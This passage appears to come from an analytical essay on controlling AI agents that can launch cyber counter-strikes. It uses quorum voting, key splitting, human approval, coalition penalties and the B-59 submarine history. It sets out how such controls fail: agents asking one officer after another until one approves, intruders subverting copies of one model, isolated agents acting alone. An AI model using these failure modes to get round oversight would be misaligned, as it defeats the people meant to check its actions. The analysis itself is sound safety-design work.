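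Whoever rebuilds the key could use it again, so the company would need a new key for every strike. Alternatively, it could use a threshold signature, in which seven agents jointly sign an order without assembling the key. The signed order should name the target and expire quickly, or approval to wipe one server could be used to wipe them all. None of this helps if one administrator can copy all nine agents' shares.

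A two-person rule is a quorum of two, usually arranged so that neither person can do both jobs. Human approval of an agent's strike works similarly if an officer holds a key that the strike requires. If the officer only gets a warning and a minute to object, the strike will go ahead whenever the officer is asleep. The company should also stop an agent from asking one officer after another until somebody agrees, because that recreates the any-one rule among the officers. Requests should be rare, because an officer who gets hundreds a day will approve many of them unread. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the dangers of multi-agent systems.

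### The submarine B-59

The best-known story about a quorum preventing a war comes from the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet navy had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo, and on 27 October 1962 American ships and aircraft cornered one of them, B-59. In what National Geographic (2016) calls the usual version, the captain could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers on board consented. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked him out of it. National Geographic adds that the exact details are controversial.

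Arkhipov's role is better documented than the rule requiring his consent. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, describes explosions beside the hull and men fainting from the heat. In his account, Savitsky could not reach the General Staff and ordered the torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote and no requirement of consent. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that other commanders from the brigade doubted that Savitsky gave the order.

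Later testimony places the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced that night. The National Security Archive (2022) relies largely on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. American planes flew low over B-59 with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In this account the order never reached the torpedo officer. *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arms Control Wonk's review of Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, describes preparations going further before Savitsky ordered the torpedo doors closed.

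Historians have not settled whose consent Savitsky needed. Svetlana Savranskaya, director of Russian programmes at the National Security Archive, said in a 2022 press report on the Archive's website that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch order. The review of Plokhy describes an agreement among the three officers to vote, which sounds more like a private promise than a naval regulation. It also notes that Plokhy does not confirm the vote took place. Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident does not mention his part in it.

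The captains, however, had oral permission to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Stricker (2023), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, relates that Ketov recalled an admiral suggesting they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. But the captain did not control the torpedo alone. Stricker reports that a designated officer slept beside it and was the only one who carried the keys. On another submarine, B-130, the weapon's security officer reportedly warned the captain that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

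The safest conclusion is that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo, that Arkhipov restrained him, and that at least one other man would have had to cooperate. A formal three-officer rule may have existed, but the evidence for it is recollections and later statements. In 2022 the Archive was still waiting for Russia to declassify its records of the operation.

What Arkhipov could see mattered at least as much as any vote he had. He could see the American signal lamp, and the blocked stairway gave him time to speak. An officer below deck would have had only the captain's word that war had begun, so his consent would have added little protection. The navy also couldn't count on having such a man in the right place. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, stresses that Arkhipov was aboard B-59 by chance.

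On the same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Two Soviet generals on the island had ordered the attack on their own, against standing orders. The American Joint Chiefs took it for a deliberate escalation by Moscow and urged Kennedy to bomb the missile site, but he declined. Moscow had forbidden such an attack, but the missile crews needed nothing from Moscow to fire.

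### The most permissive member of a coalition

Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can impose controls on every agent only when it governs all of them. Each member of a coalition governs only its own agents, so the unilateralist's curse can recur between members even if each has solved it for its own agents.

Suppose nine companies each run nine agents, all with independent errors, and each company requires a majority of its own agents before it strikes. If V is −1, each company strikes wrongly 0.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is about 6%. If one company instead lets any single agent strike on its own, that chance rises to 80%. The other eight can barely lower it by tightening their own rules, since it would still be 79% if they disarmed completely.

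The companies could adopt a joint quorum and give their attack tools to a shared body that needs signatures from seven members to use them. This binds a company only if it has no tools of its own, and AI models that can carry out network intrusions make such tools easier to get. A member that votes but ignores the result can help block strikes it dislikes and still launch the ones it favours.

Penalties can restrain such a member. If it treats the coalition's payoff as its own, it will strike without approval only when its estimate of V is higher than the penalty it expects. The best common threshold for nine independent agents was 1.45 days, so an expected penalty worth 1.45 days would have the same effect. If the coalition can trace only half of all strikes to their source, the penalty has to be twice as large. It should also apply to unapproved strikes that turn out well, because an optimist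 expects to succeed and a penalty only for failures would deter it much less. Members could deposit the money in advance, so that collecting it doesn't depend on the offender's cooperation. But no practical penalty will stop an agent that has misread its logs so badly that it expects an enormous gain.

Exclusion takes away a member's vote and its share of the benefits, but leaves it with its weapons. It may also make the member more dangerous, because a company that no longer sees the others' evidence will make larger errors. The coalition could instead keep sharing warnings with the offender but refuse to defend it. If the defence pact covered only strikes with the coalition's joint signature, a member that attacked alone could not use the pact to oblige the others to fight. The signature would also give the intruders some evidence about who had approved an attack, although they might not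 believe it.

Governments have the same difficulty with promises about military AI. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer must approve each strike, or that an officer watches a screen while a machine fires. Each government would also decide for itself whether it was complying, so the one with the more permissive reading could determine the risk to both.

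### Delay and missing voters

A group with a quorum of k has to wait for its k-th fastest approval. AI agents can vote within seconds, but people are slower. Suppose nine duty officers would all approve a strike, and that each takes an hour on average to reply, with independent, exponentially distributed waiting times. The average wait for the k-th reply, in hours, is

1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/(10−k).

The first reply arrives after about 7 minutes on average, the fifth after 45, the seventh after 80, and the ninth after nearly three hours. If a strike loses 5% of its value every hour, waiting for seven officers to reply reduces its value by about 7%. If the intruders need only ten minutes to finish their work, the same wait makes the strike useless.

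Some voters may not reply. If each of nine agents independently has an 80% chance of being reachable, at least five will be reachable 98% of the time, at least seven 74% of the time, and all nine only 13% of the time. An intruder who cuts the links between networks can do far more damage, because many agents can then become unreachable at once.

Counting only the agents that can still communicate would be a serious mistake when deciding whether to attack, because an agent cut off from all the others would then be a quorum of one, and an intruder could cut an agent off deliberately. If the company keeps the requirement at seven approvals, it will sometimes be unable to strike, but that is usually the less harmful failure when most strikes are unwise.

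### Deterrence and deadlock

An opponent who expects the voters to deadlock has less to fear. Suppose the company suffers an intrusion, and its agents must judge whether a particular group was responsible, each with 70% accuracy. The group gains G by attacking, whatever happens next, and loses R if the company strikes it. Let q₁ be the chance of a strike if the group is guilty and q₀ the chance if it is innocent. The threat deters the group only if

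(q₁ − q₀)R > G.

With a majority vote, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so the threat works if R is more than 1.25 times G. With a quorum of 7 of 9, q₁ is 46% and q₀ is 0.4%, so R must be more than about 2.2 times G. If the vote must be unanimous, the company strikes a guilty group only 4% of the time, so R must be more than about 25 times G.

The any-one rule deters intruders as poorly as unanimity does. Under it, the company is almost certain to strike a guilty group, but it also strikes an innocent one 96% of the time, so a group gains little safety by holding back. A company that wants to deter intruders therefore has reason to avoid an overly strict quorum, but not to return to the any-one rule.

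### Voters under enemy control

A quorum of 7 of 9 is hard to hijack, but three subverted agents can block every strike. If an intruder controls up to f of the n agents, the company can prevent both hijacking and blocking only by setting the quorum k greater than f but no greater than n−f. This is possible only if n is at least 2f+1. Nine agents can therefore withstand four subverted ones, but only if the quorum is five.

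These numbers assume that the intruder has to subvert agents one at a time. If the agents are copies of one model, a malicious message that takes over one could take over nine. Requiring a key from a person, or from a simple program that checks the target against a list, protects against this better than adding copies. The company must also protect the list of voters and the software that counts their approvals, because an intruder who can change either doesn't need to win a vote.

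### Weapons that always work and never misfire

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise. These goals conflict because each extra lock or approval that makes unauthorised use less likely also adds a way for a legitimate order to fail. This is known as the always/never dilemma. It is worst when an enemy's first strike could kill the leaders or cut their communications, because a rule that only the leader can authorise retaliation would then reward such a strike.

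Planners have responded by delegating some authority in advance. The Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted* reports that during the Cold War, American submarine captains could launch nuclear missiles without orders from a higher authority, an arrangement that ended in the early 1990s. If a British captain concludes, after several checks, that the chain of command has been compromised, the captain opens a handwritten note from the prime minister. The prime minister may have ordered retaliation, left the decision to the captain, or told the captain to serve under American or Australian command.

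Soviet leaders disliked delegation, according to Blair (2014), because it clashed with their tradition of central control. They dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system that automated retaliation. They also followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which let them fire when satellites and radars indicated incoming missiles, despite serious false alarms. The 1962 torpedo instructions don't fit this picture well, because they gave captains some discretion over a nuclear weapon. Perhaps the leadership controlled its long-range missiles more tightly than its torpedoes.

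Delegation brings back part of the risk that the quorum removed. If all nine agents may strike once they lose contact with headquarters, a broken cable can restore the any-one rule. The company could instead delegate to one named agent, and only for a narrow emergency that an intruder would find hard to fake. An electricity company also has less need to delegate attacks than a nuclear power does, because it can survive an intrusion without striking back, and its agents can keep repairing the damage while they wait for instructions.

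### Matching the lock to the act

The curse is milder for acts that the company can undo, so one rule for everything the agents do would be too slow for defence or too lax for attack. The company could use different rules for different acts:

| Act | Approval needed | If voters cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address or isolate an infected machine | Any one agent, with a later review | Act, and undo the step if it proves mistaken |
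| Shut down a regional control network | Two agents and a duty officer | The officer decides alone |
| Jam the intruders' servers for an hour | 7 of 9 agents and a duty officer | Do not act |
| Wipe the intruders' servers | 7 of 9 agents and a duty officer | Do not act |

The any-one rule suits the first row because speed matters and mistakes do little harm. A block could expire after an hour unless other agents confirm it, so the company could act before the agents vote. Shutting down a control network is also defensive and reversible, but customers may lose power in the meantime. Jamming belongs with the attacks even though the company can switch it off, because switching it off will not undo any retaliation it provokes. The exact quorums would depend on the agents' accuracy and the stakes.

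Armed forces have long used two-person rules and physical keys, and companies already use split cryptographic keys to guard money and data. These locks can stop a person from acting alone, but we can learn little from them about whether AI agents would vote wisely or try to get around the lock. Approval checkpoints also exist in current agent software. Quorums of AI agents for attacks, penalties for a coalition's rash members, and approval rules that vary with the act are still proposals, supported by calculation and analogy. An owner could test much of this without attacking anyone by connecting the agents to dummy servers, cutting some of their links, planting false orders, and counting how often a strike gets through without seven genuine approvals.
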